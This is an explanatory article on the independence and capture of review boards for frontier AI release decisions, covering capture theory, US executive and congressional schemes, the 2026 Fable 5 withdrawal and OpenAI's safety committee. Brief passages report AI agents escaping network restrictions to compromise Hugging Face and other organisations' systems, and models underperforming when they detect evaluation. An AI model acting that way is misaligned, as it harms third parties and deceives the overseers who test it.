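# Independence and capture of review boards for frontier AI release decisions

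## What a release review board does and what capture means

A release review board examines a decision to make an artificial intelligence model available to outsiders, and can recommend or order a different decision. The boards discussed here review frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A *release decision* may open a model to everyone, limit it to selected users, or delay or refuse the launch. The *first-stage decision* is the original decision on a planned release, which today the developer usually makes. A *second-stage review* is a re-examination of that decision by people who had no part in it.

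Courts and drug regulators have run second-stage reviews for decades, but the practice is new for frontier AI. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) concludes that outsiders to most AI laboratories can ask questions, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. Giving outsiders more power raises the old problem that the company under review may come to steer them, because it knows more about the model and has more at stake in the decision. Scholars of regulation call this *capture*, in which a regulated party's influence steers a public-interest decision towards that party's interest and against the public's.

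### One release, from training to launch

While a company is still training a model, its staff make choices that narrow what anyone can decide later. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. During training, a research or security chief with the right authority can refuse to continue. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) suggests that external evaluators could also help at this stage by studying smaller, similar models, or the training data, to predict what the full model will be able to do.

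Next, the company uses the model in its own research and software production. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, observes that this internal use often precedes release, involves the most capable versions and is among the least governed stages, because product regulation mostly takes effect at external release. A board whose remit starts at launch misses this stage, yet a model can harm outside companies without being launched. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a United Nations panel's brief, report that between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that act through software tools) in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

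Pre-release testing comes next, or overlaps with the previous step. Company teams and invited outsiders try to make the model misbehave, for instance by checking whether it would help someone acquire a biological weapon. OpenAI's GPT-4 went through six months of this testing before its launch in 2023. The testers report their findings, executives or directors decide whether to launch, and a second-stage board, if there is one, reviews the case. After launch, a company that runs the model on its own servers can still restrict or withdraw it, but it cannot recall the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) once it has published them.

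Many of the people along this route can only advise, and the company may launch against their advice. A second-stage board could have stronger powers. It might *remand* the case, sending it back to the original decision-makers with reasons. It might also conduct a *fresh review*, deciding the whole question again without deference to the earlier answer, and bind the company to the result. A veto is narrower than a binding fresh review because its holder can block a launch but cannot order one. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare a veto to the roll call before a rocket launch, when each station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket.

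### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argues that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The state can do things for a firm that the firm cannot do for itself, above all keep rivals out. One example is the weight limits that American states had set for trucks by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana capped the payload at 7,000 pounds for a truck that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, and at 14,000 pounds for a truck that served only one. Across the states, limits were looser where railway hauls were longer, which is where trucks threatened the railways least. Engstrom (2013) summarises the usual explanation for why voters put up with this,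 which is that a few firms with a great deal at stake organise more easily than a large public in which each person loses a little.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. His readers attached it to him anyway, then found capture nearly everywhere. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think they found it too easily. Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from its effects, and since every rule leaves somebody better off, anyone who looks for winners will find them. Motive is weak evidence too. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, because it satisfied the popular demand for supervision while supervising almost entirely in name. Writers have quoted the letter ever since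 as proof of capture, but it shows only that one interested lawyer expected it.

Carpenter and Moss therefore ask an accuser to establish three elements:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

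This test is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss admit that it may miss real cases. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board does not clearly meet it, although according to Stigler the board had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss call the board perhaps the nearest American example, but still find proof of industry action hard to pin down.

Applying the test to a release board requires a written standard. Carpenter suggests in the online magazine ProMarket that one way to define the public interest is to take it from statutes. Where no statute sets a standard for release, the board's charter has to set one before the first case arrives. If the charter is vague, nobody can show that a decision departed from it, and an honest board cannot rebut an accusation of capture. With a clear standard and enough cases, statistical tests can help show a departure.

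Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the public benefit of regulation but leaves some, and strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement. A weakly captured release board may still be better than none, unless its approval makes people careless. Anderljung and colleagues warn that badly designed scrutiny can create this false sense of security.

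In Stigler's account, firms wanted more regulation to keep out newcomers. Carpenter and Moss add *corrosive capture*, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Both kinds of capture are possible in frontier AI. A company that wants to launch quickly gains from a lenient board, while a large company that already sells a product may gain from a slow and expensive one. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that oversight has fixed costs, which the biggest laboratories absorb most easily. Carpenter and Moss accept that unions or activists can also bend regulation away from what the public wants, so a board that blocks every launch to please a campaign group would deserve the same suspicion as one that serves industry.

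### Money, information and culture

*Material capture* works through self-interest, for example through a bribe, a budget that depends on the regulated firms, or the prospect of a better-paid job later. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) gives the example of the Office of Thrift Supervision, a United States regulator of savings banks. The institutions it supervised paid it fees, and it seems to have courted them as customers by promising lax regulation. It let one of them, IndyMac, backdate capital injections to look sounder than it was.

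*Information capture* can occur without any favours to the regulator. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) argued that American administrative law gives participants a reason to supply too much information, because Congress and the courts never required anyone to filter it. An agency that must consider everything can be overwhelmed. A related weakness appears when the regulator relies on the firm's own calculations. Kwak, without using Wagner's label, describes how the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks calculate their capital with their internal models, which gave them room to borrow more. A release board would face both problems. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and at first found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access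 to real organisations' systems. A part-time panel given that many transcripts would depend on the company to tell it where to look.

*Cultural capture*, in which regulators come to share the outlook of the people they regulate, is the hardest kind to see. Kwak traces it to group identity, status and social networks. In 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large American financial institution, an executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors. The man, who worked for the bank's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak supports the mechanism with laboratory work. In one experiment, players offered more money to partners who wore the label "star", although the label was effectively random. This is only indirect evidence about licensing decisions. The concept is still loosely defined. *Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a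 systematic review of 39 studies, found seven descriptions of it and ten proposed mechanisms.

Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard of proof to cultural capture as to any other kind, which means showing that firms set out to shape the regulator's thinking for private gain. Kwak replies that this will be impossible to prove in most cases, and that rules which guard only against material self-interest leave other channels of influence open. Both can be right, because they address different tasks. Anyone who accuses a sitting board of capture should meet the full standard, but whoever drafts a board's rules can reasonably bar reviewers from joining the company the month after a review without proving that an earlier reviewer was corrupted.

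### Five parts of independence

Independence is too broad to check as a single property. Anderljung and colleagues break it into control over the selection and pay of evaluators, scope and methods, access, and what happens to the results. For a board that can also stop a launch, a workable division has five parts, each of which can be verified from documents and past conduct.

| Part | What to check | How it can fail on the quiet |
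|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Who picks the members, and who can dismiss them? | The company can end the contract of a reviewer it dislikes |
| Money | Who pays, and can the payer stop? | Fees dry up after an adverse finding |
| Information | Who chooses the questions, the tests and the depth of access? | Reviewers see only what the company selected |
| Authority | What can the board compel, and has it ever done so? | The power to stop exists, but its triggers never apply |
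| Publication | Who decides what outsiders learn, and when? | A confidentiality clause blocks the report |

A board can have some of these and lack others because each rests on a different instrument (a charter, a budget, an access agreement, a statute) and because they cost the company very different amounts to concede. Access leaves the launch in the company's hands, and a power to stop does not. The embedded assessors that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 illustrate the gap. These are outside evaluators who work inside the company, in Anthropic's plan with the same access as an employee. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare that plan with bank supervision and find three things missing: pay that does not come from the supervised firm, a ladder of escalating steps, and a power to act at the top of it. (Three of the four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review the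 paper recommends, as they disclose, so they have an interest of their own here.)

Earlier cases show that oversight can fail in different ways. The auditor Arthur Andersen had access to Enron and signed the company's accounts, but Enron was paying it millions. The regulator that certified the Boeing 737 MAX had legal authority but let Boeing check its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. The Swiss financial supervisor FINMA had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The FINMA case suggests that formal rules alone can't secure a board's independence, since FINMA's problem was how it used the powers it already had.

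### Two errors and who pays for them

A board can err by clearing a model it should have held (a wrongful release) or by holding a model it should have cleared (a wrongful hold). A wrongful release mostly harms people who had no say in it, such as the victims of a cyberattack. Under a wrongful hold, the applicant, the company seeking to launch, loses revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors. Users also lose the benefit of the product, and they may never learn what they missed.

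Let *p* be the probability that a release causes serious harm, *H* the size of that harm, and *B* the benefit lost by holding a model that would have caused none. Holding is the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the harm would be 99 times as large as the lost benefit, the board should hold at any probability above 1 per cent. An applicant can therefore sway the board by changing its estimate of any of these numbers, for example with reassuring test results that lower *p* or generous forecasts that raise *B*. Opponents of a launch can push the estimates the other way.

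A release review board faces pressure towards both wrongful releases and wrongful holds. Lobbying pushes it towards release, because the applicant can object to a wrongful hold, while most future victims of a wrongful release are not there to object. Fear of blame pushes it towards refusal, because the public sees a disaster but not a benefit that never arrived. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the over-cautious decision-maker to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. A board can lift a hold next month, though a competitor may have moved ahead by then, but nobody can undo the publication of weights.

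The design of the review also shifts the balance between wrongful holds and wrongful releases. If only a disappointed applicant can request a second-stage review, the reviewers will see every alleged wrongful hold but never a wrongful release. A board whose only power is a veto has the opposite problem and will miss wrongful holds.

### Why medicines are the main comparison

Public bodies decide whether a company may sell a medicine and, in many countries, whether public funds will pay for it. Those decisions resemble a release decision in the ways that matter for capture. The applicant has a large sum at stake on one ruling. The evidence is technical, and the applicant produces most of it, so it has a chance to choose what the reviewers see. This danger is an old one. Anderljung and colleagues recall that tobacco companies concealed their own data on harm for about fifty years. Applicants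 also come back. After a refusal, a drug company can make a *re-application*, a new submission to the first-stage body, and over many products it learns what that body likes. Medicine regulators have dealt with such applicants long enough to leave a record of what happens.

The comparison with drug approval has several weaknesses. Frontier launches are few, so a release board may decide only a handful of cases in a year, too few to reveal a pattern of favouritism. Unlike an approved tablet, whose formula stays the same, an AI model changes through updates, and users find new abilities by prompting it differently or connecting it to other software, so a model that looked harmless at launch may prove dangerous years later. A new medicine can also receive several years of testing, but a review of that length would outlast the commercial life of many models.

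The largest gap is that there is no agreed safety test. Benchmarks go out of date quickly as models improve, and companies can tune a product to pass them, as Volkswagen did when it built cars that met emissions limits only under test. Mehta also cites evidence that some frontier models can underperform when they detect that they are being evaluated, a problem that drugs don't present. A release board therefore has to decide what counts as a pass as well as whether the applicant has passed, and the applicant has a strong incentive to influence the standard. Medicine does offer one practice that carries over, which is registering a trial's success criteria before the trial begins. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the same for AI reviews, with an independent body defining in advance what counts as a completed review, so that the standard can't be changed to fit the result.

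## How governments review frontier models and what a developer can contest

Before June 2026, the United States government played only a small part in release decisions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after launch, but the companies still decided when to launch. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements left out some frontier companies and did not provide for telling the public about the tests. In June, federal officials restricted two models that Anthropic had already launched, then asked OpenAI to limit a third model to customers the government had approved. Neither decision went through an independent second-stage review.

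### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers model releases in section 3, where its tests concern only cyber capabilities. Several agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the following process:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and fix the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
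2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting other officials.
3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".
4. Developers and the government work together to select the trusted partners who get early access.

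Under the text, the 30-day wait comes before selected partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Press reports often describe it as a wait before public release.

Participation is voluntary. Under section 3(c), section 3 cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Under section 5(c), a clause common in executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer therefore cannot use the order to challenge its designation in court, but it keeps any rights it has under other laws. The government also keeps its other powers, because section 5(a) preserves each department's existing statutory authority and the bar on licensing limits only section 3. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict a model, which the order did not prohibit.

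The order provides for an examination but not a decision. It lists no possible outcomes and sets no consequence for a model that does badly. The Congressional Research Service adds that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part or if the review is too short to find the danger.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same Anthropic model, but Fable is for the public and Mythos has some safeguards lifted, according to a Reuters report published by TechCentral. At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter cited national security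 authorities but gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards.

The letter did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, according to the EIN Presswire press release *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

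The use of export-control law affected how Anthropic could contest the order. American law treats the transfer of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the ban could apply to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Digital Applied's *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026), a technology vendor's guide, identifies the order as an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence. Anthropic could apply for that licence. Commerce regulations also allow appeals against many export decisions, but an under secretary in the same department hears them. Anthropic would have less recourse than usual in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. It could still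 bring a constitutional claim, but that would take far longer than a product launch can be delayed.

The episode ended in negotiation, and nobody outside the negotiation ruled on whether the original order was justified. On 26 June, Anthropic said the government would let it supply Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed an export licence, as Cybersecurity News reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sources give the length of the shutdown as 18 or 19 days, depending on whether they count to the letter or to Fable 5's return. According to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic's commitments included proactively looking for security risks and dealing with them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI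 models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

Many security experts thought the government's action was unjustified. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found only risks that other publicly available models, including Chinese ones, also present. He told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times. The government may have had evidence that Stamos had not seen.

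The government's case starts with Anthropic's own warnings, earlier in 2026, that Mythos was good at finding software flaws and that malicious hackers could exploit this skill. Outside groups confirmed some of the risk. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had in effect told Washington that he had built a cyber weapon. Sacks said there was "some truth to it". An official who believed this and then heard of a way past the safeguards had a reason to act before an attack occurred.

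Another possible explanation for the June order is political. The Pentagon had classed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, an article in The Decoder, calls the resulting tension a likely factor in the order, but this is a guess about motive. Outsiders could not test either explanation because the letter lacked details and no published standard existed.

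Consulting the government beforehand had not protected Anthropic. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that the company had worked with officials to look for flaws in Fable, and that the officials did not object when it announced the launch. Anthropic had no written clearance to cite when they changed their minds.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

On 26 June, with Fable still offline, OpenAI announced that it would release its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to a small group of partners. About 20 customers had approval at the start, and OpenAI did not name them. Altman had told his staff two days earlier that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

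Responsibility for this decision is less clear than in Anthropic's case. According to The Decoder, The Information reported that the phased release came out of talks with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick then called Altman and warned him not to go ahead unless more agencies agreed. Several offices could therefore hold up the release, and none of them issued a public decision in its own name.

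The stated reason was cybersecurity. OpenAI said that the model was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's own risk threshold. But OpenAI conceded that unforeseen dangers might appear when users combined the model with other tools, which was a safety reason for a phased release. It disagreed with the government mainly over who should control the customer list. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

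OpenAI had no formal recourse because it had received a request that it could legally refuse. But it had just seen a competitor lose its newest products within hours of a letter. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks the laboratories probably decided that resisting would hurt them more than complying. If she is right, section 3(c)'s ban on mandatory licensing has little practical effect, since a developer may treat an officially voluntary review as compulsory. She puts the restricted phase at two weeks, about what Altman had told his staff to expect. No reviewer published findings when it ended.

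By August, according to De Mooy, roughly 100 approved organisations had early access to frontier models through the government's process, and nobody had published the criteria for approval. She calls this industrial policy without accountability and expects it to shut out researchers and smaller firms, who have no standing to negotiate. Early access also gives companies that buy AI a reason to lobby the officials who keep the list of approved organisations.

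### The secret framework

The executive order's deadline passed in early August. The White House said it had discussed a framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. De Mooy writes that the administration had also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its model assessments days after the order.

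A column in Semafor partly defends the White House, while conceding that nobody would trust secret approval of medicines or secret car safety tests. It argues that AI evaluation is so immature that there is not yet much of a method to hide, and that the reviews mainly give the government early notice of what is coming, including offensive cyber capabilities that any state would keep secret. This is a fair argument for classifying test questions and results, but a weaker one for concealing the rules of the procedure, because a rival state would learn little from knowing how long a review lasts or where to send an appeal.

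De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that pre-release security review of frontier models is reasonable in principle. She wants the categories of capability that trigger a review to be public, so that a developer could predict before training finished whether its model would need review, though the test questions could stay secret. Her precedent is export control. For decades the government published the thresholds at which encryption products and computers needed a licence, such as the number of bits in an encryption key, and kept its own assessment methods classified. A company could work out its obligations without knowing how the government would break the encryption.

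She would also limit the review to five possible results, each with written reasons tied to published standards:

- proceed;
- proceed with conditions;
- limited deployment;
- a delay of fixed length while more evidence arrives;
- restriction under a named legal authority.

If the review deadline passed without a decision, the developer could release the model. A developer whose release was restricted would receive the evidence and reasoning, with narrow redactions for national security, and an explanation of how to get the restriction lifted. It could also appeal to another government authority. The public would learn promptly of any restriction and get yearly figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews.

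Under these rules, the June letter would have been defective on its face because it lacked details. The GPT-5.6 request would have had to become an official decision for "limited deployment", with a responsible office and a stated reason. The appeals proposal needs more work because De Mooy does not specify which other authority would hear appeals. If its head answers to the same president, the second decision may be no less political than the first. She also describes appeal as a minimum right that companies already have in export control, but the 2018 act limits court review, so export control is a weaker model than she suggests.

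### What the FRONTIER Act would change

Congress had several competing bills by the end of 2026. The most detailed was the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It would set up two kinds of private examination and give the government a separate power to stop a model.

A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its published safety framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor could hold a financial interest in the other. The developer could pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the findings. The developer could still switch to a more lenient auditor the following year.

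The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need an *independent verification organisation*, a private assessor licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The assessor would report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were adequate, including for models used only internally. It would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not negotiate over the wording first. The company would have to give the assessor access to unredacted records, and the assessor would note any material limit on its access in the report.

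Precautions would count as adequate if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. The Under Secretary could license an assessor only after finding it independent of the AI industry, but later regulations would set the detailed conflict-of-interest rules. An assessor would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless it had committed wilful misconduct. Its main risk would be losing its licence, which could happen if a model it had verified proved unsafe.

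Neither the auditor nor the assessor could stop a release. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model. The risk would have to be one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack. A contested order would follow this timetable:

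- The Secretary issues a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger leaves no time.
- The developer has 10 days to apply for a hearing. The Secretary must share the information behind the order, show that adequate evidence supports it, and decide within 30 days of the application.
- The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable on a fresh finding.
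- The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then in the appeals court there. The order stays in force meanwhile unless a judge suspends it.

This would give developers much more than Anthropic had in June, above all reasons and a right to see the evidence, but not a prompt, independent decision. The Secretary who issued the order would also decide the hearing, perhaps through an officer the Secretary chose, so the hearing would not be a second-stage review. A judge would be the first outsider to examine the case, but could not review it afresh and could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one was issued, except on constitutional claims, so a shutdown of 18 or 19 days could end before the case reached a judge.

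The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over a restriction that bypassed it. An administration might still try to avoid the clause by giving a milder reason, such as foreign access harming national security without threatening a catastrophe. The June letter was so vague that it is hard to say whether the clause would have applied to it.

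Only the developer gets a hearing and can apply to have an order removed. People who feared that the Secretary was wrongly leaving a dangerous model on sale would have no equivalent procedure.

### Rival proposals in Congress

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would require covered models to undergo NSA review for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers before launch. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the review would last 30 days and could be extended once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before launching, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the staff and security clearances to replace government reviewers. That is a weakness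 of the FRONTIER Act's assessors when the relevant threat information is classified. But the public would have even less information for judging an intelligence agency that reviews models in secret.

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a covered incident, rather than review the system at launch. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing and involve a system that the company offers to others. Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. As written, the bill might not cover that breach, because it began inside an internal test of an unreleased model.

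Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would let the government block a release only for a near-term risk on roughly the FRONTIER Act's scale. The law firm Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and that no other agency could suspend a model. The judge would rule before the model was stopped, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a court becomes involved only afterwards. This arrangement offers the best protection against a politically motivated order. It also suits Anthropic, and in an emergency the public would bear the risk while the court considered the request.

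### States, the White House Accord and the European Union

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of this clause. A federal law with weak audit provisions could therefore reduce scrutiny of developers.

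Two California bills from 2025 addressed the quality of AI auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have received some protection in injury lawsuits, but developers could still have released models without certification. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a channel for reporting their misconduct. Such a register would help a release board check the record of any auditor it hired. Neither bill, as introduced, offered a way to appeal a release decision.

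The White House Accord of late September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the principles "morally binding", according to MeriTalk. Nobody can enforce them in court, so a company that dismissed an auditor for criticizing it would risk only embarrassment and the administration's displeasure.

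The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) already provides stronger powers, though it does not require approval before launch. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger large enough to affect the whole EU market. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. Under Article 94 and the EU's market surveillance rules, the provider is entitled to written reasons and normally to a hearing.

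A provider can challenge the Commission's binding decisions in the EU courts. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction over them, so it can cancel, reduce or increase the amount. It reviews other measures more narrowly, concentrating on whether the Commission acted lawfully. The judges are independent of the Commission, but the Act sets no short deadline for their ruling, so a company could win its case after the model is obsolete.

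| Scheme | Who appoints the reviewer? | Who pays? | Can it stop a release? | Who may appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The government; the NSA director designates models | Existing agency budgets | No, participation is voluntary | Nobody under the order itself |
| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | Commerce Department officials review the case themselves | Public funds | Yes, through a licence requirement | The company, mostly inside the department |
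| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The developer hires auditors and assessors; Commerce licenses the assessors | The developer | Only the Secretary of Commerce can | The developer, to the Secretary and then the courts |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA reviews models itself | Public funds | Generally yes, until the developer follows the recommendations | MeriTalk describes no appeal |
| White House Accord | The company, with an external auditor | Presumably the company | No legal power | Nobody |
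| EU AI Act | The Commission, which may bring in experts | Public funds | Yes, by restriction or withdrawal | The provider, to the EU courts |

### The position in December 2026

None of the federal bills had become law by the start of December. Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027, to recommend how to oversee the technology. Clayton has said that the group is considering mandatory incident reports, and that the government should be "the cop on the beat" without holding developers back. The force is part of the same executive branch that made the June decisions, so its recommendations will not be an independent review of them.

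*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. To pass a law, they will still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would displace only weaker state laws, and she wants to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes.

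## Company boards and trusts that can stop a release

While the federal bills are pending in Congress, the closest check on a developer's executives is a body the company set up. OpenAI has a board committee that can hold back a model, and Anthropic has a trust that elects directors. Meta funds an outside board whose rulings bind it, but only on social media posts.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

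At first, the committee could only make recommendations. OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024 as a group of four directors, including Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would examine. In September, OpenAI made it an "independent Board oversight committee" without Altman (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were the chief executive of Quora, a retired general who had run the NSA, and a former general counsel of Sony.

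Senior managers brief the committee on safety evaluations before a major launch. Accounts differ on whether the committee can stop the launch alone. The Decoder reported in 2024 that the committee held the power to delay a launch "along with the full board". A few months later, OpenAI (2025) said the committee itself had authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, and Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* calls that authority final. If the committee needs the full board's agreement, directors who never attended the safety briefing could outvote it.

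OpenAI's safety committee was independent of management but not of the company. Peters, in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*, contrasted it with Meta's Oversight Board, whose members do not sit on Meta's board of directors.

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 changed the committee's legal position. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit, under the control of a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan for a year and could have opposed it. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI, and Delaware issued a statement of no objection. Under the resulting arrangements:

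- The committee belongs to the Foundation's board and oversees safety across the whole group, according to the OpenAI Foundation.
- The Foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors, as a law firm's summary on Mondaq explains.
- When directors decide safety questions, they may not consider shareholders' financial interests, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).
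- Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, must hold no seat on the company's board. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out this condition, along with a duty to give the attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes.

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, so he appears to be one of the two directors that Delaware required. The condition allows other committee members to sit on both boards, and Bret Taylor chairs both.

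Christiano is unlikely to defer to OpenAI. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee's work does not yet meet that standard. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted or changed a launch, because its proceedings are confidential. Not For Private Gain writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval over releases. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a power to stop is "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it.

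### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

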